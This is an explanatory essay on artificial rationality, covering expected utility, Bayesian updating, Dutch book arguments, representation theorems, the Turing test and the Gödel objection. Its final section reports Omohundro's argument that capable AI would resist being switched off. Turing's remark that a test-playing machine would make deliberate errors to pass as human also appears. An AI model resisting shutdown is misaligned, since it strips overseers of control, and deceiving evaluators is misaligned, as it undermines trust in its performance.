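# Can machines be rational? The debate over artificial rationality and its limits

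## What would it mean for a machine to be rational?

The debate over artificial rationality is about whether a machine can believe and choose well by the standards that philosophers and economists apply to people. Most writers take their standard from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. An agent is rational by this standard if its degrees of belief are consistent with one another, it revises them properly when it gets new evidence, and it chooses the option it expects to be best.

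Researchers do not agree that this is what "rational" should mean when the agent is a program. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no unified definition. Some writers mean the decision closest to a human's, others the best outcome, and others a good outcome in the shortest time. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist, and Brian Hedden, a philosopher, first taught a course on the question at MIT in autumn 2025. They do not offer students an answer, according to *The philosophical puzzle of rational artificial intelligence*, an article from MIT's school of humanities and social sciences. One student came away unsure whether the irrational ones were humans, machine learning systems or "math and logic itself".

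### Rational belief and rational action

Rational belief concerns what an agent takes to be true and how strongly, while rational action concerns what the agent does, given what it believes and wants. An agent can easily have one without the other. A weather program can hold well-founded beliefs about tomorrow's weather without ever choosing anything. A trading program with a faulty price feed can make the right trades for the prices it believes are correct and still lose money on all of them.

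Decision theorists represent an agent's beliefs and desires with numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and a utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. Credences or preferences are coherent if they are consistent with one another, even if the credences are inaccurate or the preferences are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this standard as a "minimal account of rationality" because it sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in the situation at hand. Instrumental rationality is the choice of good means to given ends, and the encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of it.

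### Three readings of the question

A simple device is enough to show that "can a machine be rational?" has more than one meaning. A water pump has an acoustic sensor that monitors it for cracks and a relay that cuts the power whenever the sensor raises an alarm. In this example, the best policy is to cut the power when there is an alarm and otherwise leave the pump on.

On the as-if reading, a machine is rational if its choices fit the theory, so the relay counts as rational whether or not anything inside it represents a probability. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* applies the same view to people, saying that rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". The theory is used to judge the results of a decision procedure, and the agent may use any procedure, or none that anyone would recognise.

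The reasoning reading is stricter because it requires the choices to come about by good reasoning. The relay fails this test, because an engineer did all the reasoning before anyone switched it on. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi draw a similar line between rational reasoning and rational behaviour, and say that behaviour is easier to build and to assess, since an observer can see it. Much of the argument over large language models (neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions) is about whether they meet the stricter standard. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) credits an OpenAI model with solving a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, yet calls the science of whether such systems reason "far from settled". That doubt would puzzle someone who cares only about the as-if reading, which judges a system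 by its behaviour.

The ends reading concerns whether a machine can assess its own aims. The relay cannot assess whether the pump is worth protecting. The philosopher of technology Yuk Hui thinks no machine could make such a judgment. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* reports his view that no machine could be morally autonomous as Kant understood the term. An autonomous being uses its reason to set its own laws, whereas a machine, by definition, follows rules that someone else has imposed. This claim depends on the definition, so test scores cannot refute it.

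People who disagree about whether machines can be rational often read the question differently. An economist who calls the relay rational and a Kantian who says it is not may agree on every fact about it. The rest of the theory is easiest to understand with numbers, which apply mostly to the as-if reading.

### Expected utility and the pump

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the option will lead to it. For an option A with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on:

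EU(A) = P(o₁) × U(o₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂) + …

The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a machine replaces the relay and has to decide for itself, before any sensor has reported, whether to keep the pump running. Its credence that the pump is cracked is 0.2. Running a cracked pump has a utility of −100, running a sound one has a utility of 0, and shutting down has a utility of −15 either way.

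| | Crack (0.2) | No crack (0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| Shut down | −15 | −15 | −15 |

Running has an expected utility of 0.2 × −100 + 0.8 × 0 = −20. Shutting down gives −15 whatever the state of the pump, so the machine should shut down, even though four times in five the pump will be fine and the shutdown unnecessary. The two options have the same expected utility when the machine's credence in a fault is 0.15, and shutting down is better at any higher credence.

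The rule needs the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If shutting down had a utility of −25, the outcomes would still rank the same from best to worst (a sound pump running, a shutdown, a cracked pump running), but the machine should now keep the pump on, because the expected utility of doing so is −20.

Philosophers also disagree about how to interpret "credence that the option will lead to it". In the pump example, the machine's choice is no evidence about whether the pump is already cracked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's choice is evidence about something already settled. A predictor who has been right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take an open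 box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theorists treat the choice as evidence about what the closed box contains, so on their formula leaving the $1,000 has the higher expected utility. Causal decision theorists count only what the choice can bring about, and they recommend taking both boxes. Two machines could therefore each maximise expected utility, under different formulas, and choose differently.

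It is also not obvious why an agent should go by a weighted average at all. One defence appeals to the long run. Over a great many pumps like this one, running them all will almost certainly cost close to 20 per pump, while shutting them all down costs 15. This is a good argument for a factory with a great many pumps, but a much weaker one for a choice made only once. Even in the long run, the laws of large numbers give only a high probability of ending near the average. The other main defence is based on the agent's preferences and does not need repetition. It is covered after the question of belief.

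### Revising a credence

Now suppose that the sensor reports before the machine decides. It catches 90% of cracks, and it gives a false alarm in 10% of sound pumps. Bayes' rule gives the credence that the machine should have after an alarm:

P(crack given alarm) = P(alarm given crack) × P(crack) ÷ P(alarm)

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a thousand pumps. Two hundred have cracks, and the sensor raises an alarm for 180 of them. Eight hundred are sound, and it raises an alarm for 80 of those. So 180 of the 260 pumps that set off an alarm have a crack, and the credence after an alarm is 180 ÷ 260, or about 0.69. The sensor stays silent for the other 740, of which 20 have a crack, so silence lowers the credence to 20 ÷ 740, or about 0.03.

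After an alarm, running has an expected utility of about −69, so the machine should shut down. After silence, the figure is about −3, so it should keep running. If the machine follows the sensor, it loses 15 for each of the 260 shutdowns and 100 for each of the 20 cracks that the sensor missed. The total loss is 5,900, or 5.9 per pump, compared with 15 per pump without the sensor. More accurate beliefs reduce losses only by changing the machine's choices, so the sensor would make no difference if the machine were going to shut down whatever the reading.

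That policy is the relay's policy, which is why the relay looked rational. But move both devices to a newer plant where one pump in a hundred has a crack. Of a thousand pumps there, ten have cracks and nine of the ten produce an alarm, while 99 of the 990 sound ones produce a false alarm. The credence after an alarm is now 9 ÷ 108, about 0.08, which is below the turning point of 0.15. A machine that knows the plant's record and applies Bayes' rule will run on through the alarm. The relay will cut the power. One can still describe the relay as acting on credences, but they are the credences of the old plant. So the as-if reading and the reasoning reading are not wholly separate: a device that does no reasoning may fit the theory in the conditions its engineer had in mind and drift away from it elsewhere. (The converse worry, that working everything out takes time a machine may not have, leads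 to bounded optimality, the standard of running the best program that the machine's hardware and time allow.)

Philosophers call the norm behind Bayes' rule Conditionalization. In the version in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), an agent ought to plan to update on new evidence by conditioning on it.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

The classic argument that an agent's credences, including a machine's, should obey the rules of probability uses bets. It goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. It assumes that an agent with a credence of 0.6 in a claim regards 0.60 as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.5 that it will not. A bookmaker sells it both bets for 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Exactly one of the bets pays 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whether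 or not it rains.

A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together a certain loss. If the two credences added up to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would instead buy both bets from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that an agent is open to a Dutch book if its betting prices break any of the axioms of probability: no probability is below 0, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that given suitable limits on the allowable bets, nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms. Without the converse, the argument would be worth little, because obeying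 the axioms might not protect the agent.

It is less clear how much this proves about rationality. The agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that the same incoherence can also guarantee a gain. If a foolish bookmaker bought the bets on rain and on no rain from the agent at the agent's prices, the agent would collect 1.10 and pay out 1. Hájek shows that the argument can be repaired by assuming that the agent accepts favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, but his objection still shows that losing money cannot be the real fault. The loss seems better understood as a symptom of inconsistent valuation, which is closer to how Ramsey and de Finetti saw it. The two bets together guarantee a payment of 1, but the agent has priced them at 1.10, so it values the same payment at two different prices.

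The size of the guaranteed loss measures how incoherent a set of credences is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) scores language models' forecasts by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them.

David Lewis extended the argument to changes of credence over time, which the pump can illustrate. Suppose the machine starts with the same credences as before but plans, if the alarm sounds, to move its credence in a crack to 0.50 instead of 0.69. A bookmaker who knows the plan does the following.

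1. Before the sensor reports, he sells the machine a bet for 0.69 that pays 1 if there is a crack, with a full refund if there is no alarm. By the machine's present credences the price is fair.
2. He also sells it a small side bet for 0.05 that pays 0.19 if the alarm sounds. This is fair as well, since the credence in an alarm is 0.26.
3. If the sensor stays silent, he refunds the 0.69 and keeps the 0.05.
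4. If the alarm sounds, he pays out the 0.19 and then offers to buy back the first bet for 0.50. The machine now thinks this a fair price and sells. It has lost 0.19 on the first bet and made 0.14 on the side bet.

Either way it is down 0.05. A machine that planned to move to 0.69 would give the bookmaker no such opening.

Coherence does not require accuracy. A machine that gives a credence of 0.01 to rain and 0.99 to no rain in the middle of a monsoon is coherent. No Dutch book can be made against it, though it would soon lose money on ordinary bets about the weather. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) similarly cautions that the sure loss in its own Dutch book result exposes an inconsistency between valuations but does not imply that any of the predictions is empirically wrong.

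### The four axioms and the representation theorem

The Dutch book concerns credences, but the case for maximising expected utility rests mainly on a result about preferences that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Keeping the pump running is a lottery in this sense, with a 0.2 chance of losing 100 and a 0.8 chance of losing nothing. They laid down four axioms for the agent's preferences.

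Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is more demanding than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, where an agent may have no settled view without seeming irrational.

Transitivity requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. An agent whose preferences run in a circle can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together leave it certainly worse off.

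Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B. So the agent will risk even a terrible outcome for the sake of a better one, if the chance of the terrible outcome is small enough. Many people reject this when offered $10 to take a small risk of death, yet they will cross a busy road to pick up a $10 note, which also carries a small risk of death.

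Independence requires that the agent's preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with some third lottery, so whatever the options share should not affect the choice. This axiom has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. The organiser then changes the same 66 tickets in both options to pay nothing, which leaves a choice between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500. Many of the same people now switch to the $2,500. This violates Independence, because the change was the same in both options. Their reason is that a small risk of ending with nothing is worse when they could have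 had a sure thing. That does not sound foolish, and decision theorists still disagree about whether people should change their choices or the axiom should be rejected.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. The continuity axiom makes it possible to measure the utilities. If a sound running pump has a utility of 1 and a cracked one has a utility of 0, we can find the utility of a shutdown from the gamble between them that the machine likes exactly as much. The machine is indifferent when the chance of a crack is 0.15, so a shutdown has a utility of 0.85. Running the pump has an expected utility of 0.8 on this scale, so the advice is still to shut it down.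 The theorem fixes utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

This theorem takes its probabilities as given, as in a casino game. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem, which derives both a utility function and a single set of credences from preferences that obey his axioms. It requires a very large set of imaginary options, because every outcome needs an act that produces it in every possible state of the world. Critics have noted that these include an act that brings bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out the human race.

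According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing a conclusion about rationality from representation theorems like these requires three premises. The first is that the axioms are requirements of rational preference, which cases like Allais's put in doubt. The second is that an agent that obeys the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, which is the only premise the mathematics proves. The third is that an agent that can be represented this way really has those credences and utilities. This does not follow from the second, because the same preferences can also be represented with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability and a rule of choice other than maximising expected utility, and behaviour alone does not show which representation is true. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems can neither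 explain what credences and utilities are nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

This last gap matters more for a machine than for a person, because we already assume that people have beliefs and desires of some kind. An agent is an as-if maximiser if its choices fit some credences and utilities, whatever goes on inside it. A relay with no numbers in it may therefore qualify over the few choices it faces. A program may fail to qualify because of a rounding error, even if it stores a credence for every state and a utility for every outcome and multiplies them.

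## How did Turing and his critics frame the question?

At first, people asked whether machines could think, and hardly anyone asked whether they could be rational. As with the relay, anyone can watch what a machine does, but people disagree about what has to go on inside it. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing in the 1930s, proposed to judge machines by what they do. Some critics replied that performing well proves nothing about thought, and others argued that a theorem of logic rules out certain human abilities for any machine. Many computer scientists later left that argument to philosophers and asked whether a machine chooses well, a question decision theory can address.

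### A test in place of a definition

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaced it. He thought that defining the words by their common use would mean answering the question with an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He instead described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and the usual version today sets a computer against a person of either sex.

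Because the answers are typed, the interrogator can't judge the contestants by looks or voice, but can ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The sample answer to the sum, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, though he explains later that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. A machine therefore does better on the test by resembling a person, even at tasks people do badly.

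Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so fail his test. He called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point by calling the test a qualifying one, meaning that passing is evidence of human-level intelligence but failing is not evidence of its absence.

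Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces Turing's test to the closing paragraphs of *Intelligent Machinery*, a report Turing wrote in 1948. This earlier version was limited to chess. A weak player faces either another weak player or someone working through a chess program by hand, and has to guess which.

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He was more cautious in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which was recorded on 10 January 1952 and broadcast four days later, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*. Turing imagined a jury questioning the machine, and when Newman asked about a contest with no questions barred, he thought it would take at least a hundred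 years. The two estimates are compatible, since fooling three people in ten for five minutes is much easier than succeeding in an unrestricted contest.

Turing's fifty-year prediction had not come true by 2000. At that year's Loebner Prize competition, interrogators identified the machines every time, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators hold five-minute conversations with a person and a model side by side. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Few people concluded that this settled the argument about machine thought, so evidently not everyone had accepted Turing's question as a replacement for the original.

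In 1949 Jefferson had said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that, taken strictly, this standard would leave each of us unsure that anyone else thinks, and that we get by on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that examiners already use something like his game in oral examinations, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by heart. This is a fair reply to someone who demands direct access to the machine's feelings, but a weaker one to a critic who asks only how the machine produced its answers. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing during the war, pointed out in 1959 that a machine could in principle pass by storing a suitable answer to every possible question. Nobody could build such a store, but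 a machine that had one would need only memory to pass, and Good presumed that thinking was more than that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Descartes, who held in 1637 that a machine could never arrange its words to suit whatever anyone said to it, and that it would fail at some tasks however well it did at others. He called reason "a universal instrument" and thought a machine needed a special arrangement of its parts for each action. Turing had a mathematical answer to the second claim. In the 1930s he had shown that a single machine, given the right instructions, can carry out any computation that any other machine can. He argued in a 1951 radio talk that if the workings of a brain can be calculated at all, a digital computer with enough storage and speed could imitate it. His argument depends on that condition, which the objection from Gödel's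 theorem challenges.

### Machines that learn and make mistakes

People in 1950 commonly said that machines cannot make mistakes. Turing thought they were confusing two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a breakdown, such as when a faulty part makes a machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion is a false statement from a machine that is working perfectly. A machine that generalizes from experience is bound to make errors of conclusion occasionally, because generalizing sometimes leads to false results.

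The machine that follows its sensor still runs a cracked pump in 20 cases out of a thousand, even though nothing has malfunctioned. These errors don't make it irrational, because its low credence in a crack was right for the evidence it had. To avoid every error of this sort, an agent would have to know the answers beforehand.

Turing doubted that programmers could write out an adult mind. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate, about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years, even if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead building something like a child's mind and educating it, so that the machine would learn to draw conclusions from experience. *Intelligent Machinery* had already described "unorganized" machines, which he compared to the cortex of an infant, and how they could be trained with rewards and punishments. In one example, the training continued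 until the machine's organization resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory.

By 1950 Turing had defined reward and punishment without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes whatever the machine has just done less likely to happen again, and a reward makes it more likely. He taught a simple machine a few things this way, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that teaching only by reward and punishment is slow, because the number of signals limits how much information the teacher can pass on. The machine would therefore also need to take instructions in a language.

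Turing noted that someone who teaches a machine instead of programming it will often have little idea what is going on inside it, but can still roughly predict what it will do. He also noted that what a machine has learnt never gives a completely certain result, because if it did, the machine could not unlearn it. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, a credence of exactly 1 stays at 1 whatever evidence arrives, so an agent that may need to revise a belief cannot hold it with certainty.

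In the same paper Turing imagined a machine with a complete system of logic built in. At each stage the rules permit many next steps, and the machine has to pick one. These choices, he wrote, separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both may be sound. He also warned philosophers and mathematicians against assuming that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. The standard axioms of probability make much the same assumption, which causes problems for any real computer.

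### Scoring evidence by rule

Turing had a working method for drawing uncertain conclusions well before he wrote about learning machines, but the British government kept it secret. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, describes how he used it against the version of the Enigma cipher machine that the German navy used. The method rests on the ratio between how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. Turing took its logarithm and multiplied by ten, and called the unit a deciban:

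score = 10 × log₁₀ [P(evidence given H) ÷ P(evidence given not-H)]

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a clerk could add up the scores of separate pieces of evidence. With the pump's sensor, an alarm is nine times as probable with a crack (0.9) as without one (0.1), so it scores about +9.5 decibans, and silence scores −9.5. The starting odds of a crack are one to four, which is −6.0 on the same scale. An alarm brings the total to +3.5, which corresponds to odds of 2.25 to one, or a credence of 0.69, as Bayes' rule gave before. If a second sensor of the same kind also raises an alarm, the total rises to 13.1 and the credence to 0.95. The addition is valid only if the sensors err independently, which they might not if they shared a faulty cable.

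Turing also worked out when to stop gathering evidence. His sequential test continued until the total was high enough to accept a hypothesis or low enough to drop it. The statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard each came up with the same idea independently.

The naval Enigma used three wheels from a set of eight, in any order, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements. The Bombe, the electromechanical device that tested arrangements, needed about 20 minutes for each, so one Bombe would have taken 112 hours to test them all. Under favourable circumstances, Turing's procedure, called Banburismus, could identify the right-hand wheel, which left 7 × 6 = 42 arrangements, or 14 hours of testing.

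As Zabell notes, Banburismus was a paper-and-pencil method, and people supplied the hypotheses, so it was not a machine that reasoned. But in 1950 Turing described the digital computer as a device that can do whatever a human clerk could do by following fixed rules. By that standard, he had already reduced one kind of judgment about evidence to something a machine could do. From 1943 Good worked in a section at Bletchley Park that used Colossus, an early electronic machine, to compile statistics on another German cipher, and he brought Turing's methods with him.

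In 1959 Good asked whether a machine could make probability judgments of its own. By a probability judgment he meant a comparison, such as believing one claim on some evidence more strongly than another claim on other evidence. He pictured the mathematics of probability as a black box. A person feeds in judgments, and the box returns their consequences and reveals any inconsistencies. A computer could easily do this, but in his view it would only be deducing. Its judgments would be its own only if they did not follow from those its operator had put in.

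This led him to an apparent paradox. A machine's judgments look like applications of a rule if an engineer specifies exactly how it is to form them, but a machine that prints judgments at random soon contradicts itself. Good proposed a partly random electrical network, somewhat like a brain, which a trainer would reward or punish after each judgment. He suggested, among other things, pouring a chemical over the network so that the components it had just used would fire more easily in future. He thought the theory of expected utility might help keep the machine reasonably rational, by having it play chess or make bets. In his view, if the result was sensible and very complicated, one could fairly say that the machine made its own judgments, because nobody would know how it made them.

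The last step is doubtful. Whether engineers understand a network is a fact about the engineers, and it would be strange if a machine stopped making judgments once someone worked out its wiring. Good's other condition is better, that the judgments should go beyond what people put in and still be coherent. Large language models plausibly meet the first half of this condition, since they get their abilities from training, but whether their judgments are coherent has to be tested.

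### The objection from Gödel's theorem

The argument against machine minds starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine could check any proof.

1. Take any formal system F that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and suppose that it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
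2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true if and only if F contains no proof of G.
3. Suppose F did contain a proof of G. Checking a proof is routine arithmetic, so F could also prove that the proof exists. But that amounts to proving that G is false, and F would be inconsistent after all.
4. So F contains no proof of G. That is the very condition under which G is true, so G is true and F cannot prove it.

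The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). A machine that proves arithmetical statements works by fixed rules, so some formal system describes everything it can prove. That system has a sentence G which the machine cannot prove, but a person who follows the four steps can see that G is true. The same argument applies to any machine, so Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

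Turing had discussed an early form of the objection eleven years earlier, and he preferred to put it in terms of his own work on machines. Suppose a machine M answers questions about what other machines will do. An engineer builds a machine D that uses M to predict whether D will ever answer "yes". If M answers "yes", D never answers, and if M answers "no", D answers "yes". So M either gives a wrong answer about D or never answers.

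Turing's short reply was that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He granted that we feel superior when a machine gives a wrong answer, but people often give wrong answers too. He added that we can only triumph over one machine at a time, and there might always be another that is cleverer. This last point does not work against Lucas, because if a person is a machine, he or she is a particular machine, and Lucas would only need to beat that one.

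Turing gave another, deeper reply in his 1947 lecture on the ACE, which the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* lists as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. He argued that the theorems apply to a machine that is never allowed to be wrong, but put no limit on the intelligence of one that sometimes makes mistakes. Step 1 supposes that F is consistent, but a system that describes a person, including all the hasty and mistaken things that person would assert, may well be inconsistent.

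Hilary Putnam pressed this point in 1960. The four steps prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that as well as any mathematician can. To outdo the machine, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and another theorem of Gödel's shows that F cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust the consistency of a small, familiar system, but nobody, including Lucas, has such assurance about a system that captured everything he would ever assert as mathematics.

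Lucas replied that people are fallible but not inconsistent in the way a formal system can be, because they give up a contradiction when someone points it out. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. But a programmer can also write a program that withdraws one of two conflicting statements when it finds them. And mathematicians have trusted systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it.

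Similar sentences can be written about people. C. H. Whiteley suggested one in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he does not, it is true, and everyone else can see that it is. This does not show that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose I discover that my methods of proof amount to a formal system F. I trust my own methods, so I also trust F with the statement "I am F" added to it. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true, although the system cannot prove it. This is a contradiction, because the larger system was supposed to cover everything I could prove once I knew that I was F. Penrose concluded that I cannot be F, and he looked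 to unknown physics for brain processes that no computer could carry out. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from Penrose's assumption that I can be certain my own methods are sound. A reasoner with that certainty runs into contradiction whether or not it is a machine, so the argument counts against the certainty rather than against the possibility that I am a machine.

The argument still supports a limit on self-knowledge, much as Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967. If I am a consistent machine, I cannot prove both which machine I am and that it is consistent. That limit is interesting, but it is compatible with being a machine.

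The argument has even less force against rationality in the sense of decision theory, because a rational agent does not need proof. A machine can treat the consistency of F as a hypothesis, supported by the fact that generations of mathematicians have looked for a contradiction and found none. Suppose it gives this a credence of 0.999. It can prove that G is true if and only if F is consistent, so coherence requires it to give G a credence of 0.999 as well. It now believes the sentence it cannot prove, on much the same grounds as a human mathematician. (Turing's theorem does cause trouble for decision theory in another way, since some of what the ideal demands turns out to be impossible to compute.)

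### From thinking to acting rationally

Early artificial intelligence was largely about proof. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed their Logic Theorist at the Dartmouth conference in 1956, and the program went on to prove 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. A proof is either valid or not, so nobody needed a theory of rational choice to judge a program's results until programs had to act in the world.

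In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Newell proposed to describe a machine by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows, leaving out how it stores or processes any of this. We then predict its behaviour with a single law, the principle of rationality: if the machine knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. The machine's knowledge is whatever we have to attribute to it for these predictions to be correct. An engineer can therefore say that a robot knows the door is locked without having found a statement of that fact in its memory.

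Newell admitted that the principle often leaves the choice open. It does not determine what the agent should do when two actions lead to the same goal or when its goals conflict, and it helps little when the agent is unsure. Before the sensor reports, the machine in charge of the pump has the goals of keeping the pump running and not wrecking it, but it has no way to tell whether there is a crack, so no action is known to achieve both. Expected utility does settle the choice, as the earlier calculation showed.

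Jon Doyle, a computer scientist, made the case for this richer theory in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992). He expected the economic theory of rationality to become as important as logic for building machines that reason, and he surveyed a growing body of work that used probability and utility for this purpose. Logic determines which conclusions follow from which premises, but not which conclusions are worth drawing. "The pump is cracked" implies that the pump is cracked or it is Tuesday, that the pump is cracked or it is Wednesday, and so on without end. A machine that drew all these conclusions would be perfectly logical but would never get to the switch. Doyle treated reasoning as a series of choices with benefits and drawbacks. Turing had made the same point about brilliant and footling reasoners, but Doyle's approach included a theory of what makes one step better than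 another. Reasoners also have limited time, and Simon and Good had each proposed more modest standards of rationality to account for this.

The change of subject became standard with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they divide the field by its goals. Researchers may want machines that think or machines that act, and may judge them against either human beings or ideal rationality.

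| | Human standard | Ideal rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | A program that follows the steps people take when they solve a puzzle | A program that derives theorems by valid rules |
| Acting | A machine that passes Turing's test | A machine that chooses the option with the highest expected utility |

Russell and Norvig organised their book around rational action. They reasoned that correct inference is only one way of acting well, since someone who touches a hot stove does better to pull away by reflex than to deliberate. They also pointed out that engineers learned to build aircraft by studying aerodynamics, and that nobody judges an aeroplane by whether a pigeon would mistake it for another pigeon.

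The new standard has three advantages. It is mathematical, so researchers can work out in advance what a machine ought to do and measure how far it falls short. It also allows a machine to be better than people, whereas adding too well would count against it in Turing's game. And it applies to machines that can't hold a conversation, such as pump controllers.

The standard can assess a machine's actions only against a goal. A machine that answers 105621 acts rationally if it is trying to win Turing's game and badly if it is trying to add, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between the two aims. It also leaves out Jefferson's demand that a machine know what it has written, and the question of how the machine arrives at its choices. John Searle revived that question in 1980 with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without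 understanding the language. Good's imaginary store of answers would also count as rational under this standard if the answers were right.

Russell and Norvig recommended rational action as a goal for engineers, so their textbook definition also does not imply that machines will become rational in this sense. It is a much stronger claim that any sufficiently capable machine will end up maximising expected utility, whatever its builders intended.

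## Would a capable machine have to maximise expected utility?

Engineers can choose whether to build a machine that maximises expected utility, but some writers on AI think the choice will hardly matter in the end. They argue that others can exploit any agent that departs from expected utility theory, and that capable machines would not allow this, so they would all end up acting as maximisers.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, whatever their original design. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. Rivals have a reason to look for such weaknesses, so markets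 and natural selection tend to remove them, but only the ones that rivals already exploit. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite its own program would remove every weakness it could find, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He thought that even a chess-playing robot would then resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it could not win games while switched off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument widely known. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) quotes him comparing a family of theorems to spotlights on one mathematical structure. He argues that if an agent never gives up things it wants without getting something in return, we can view it as maximising expected utility.

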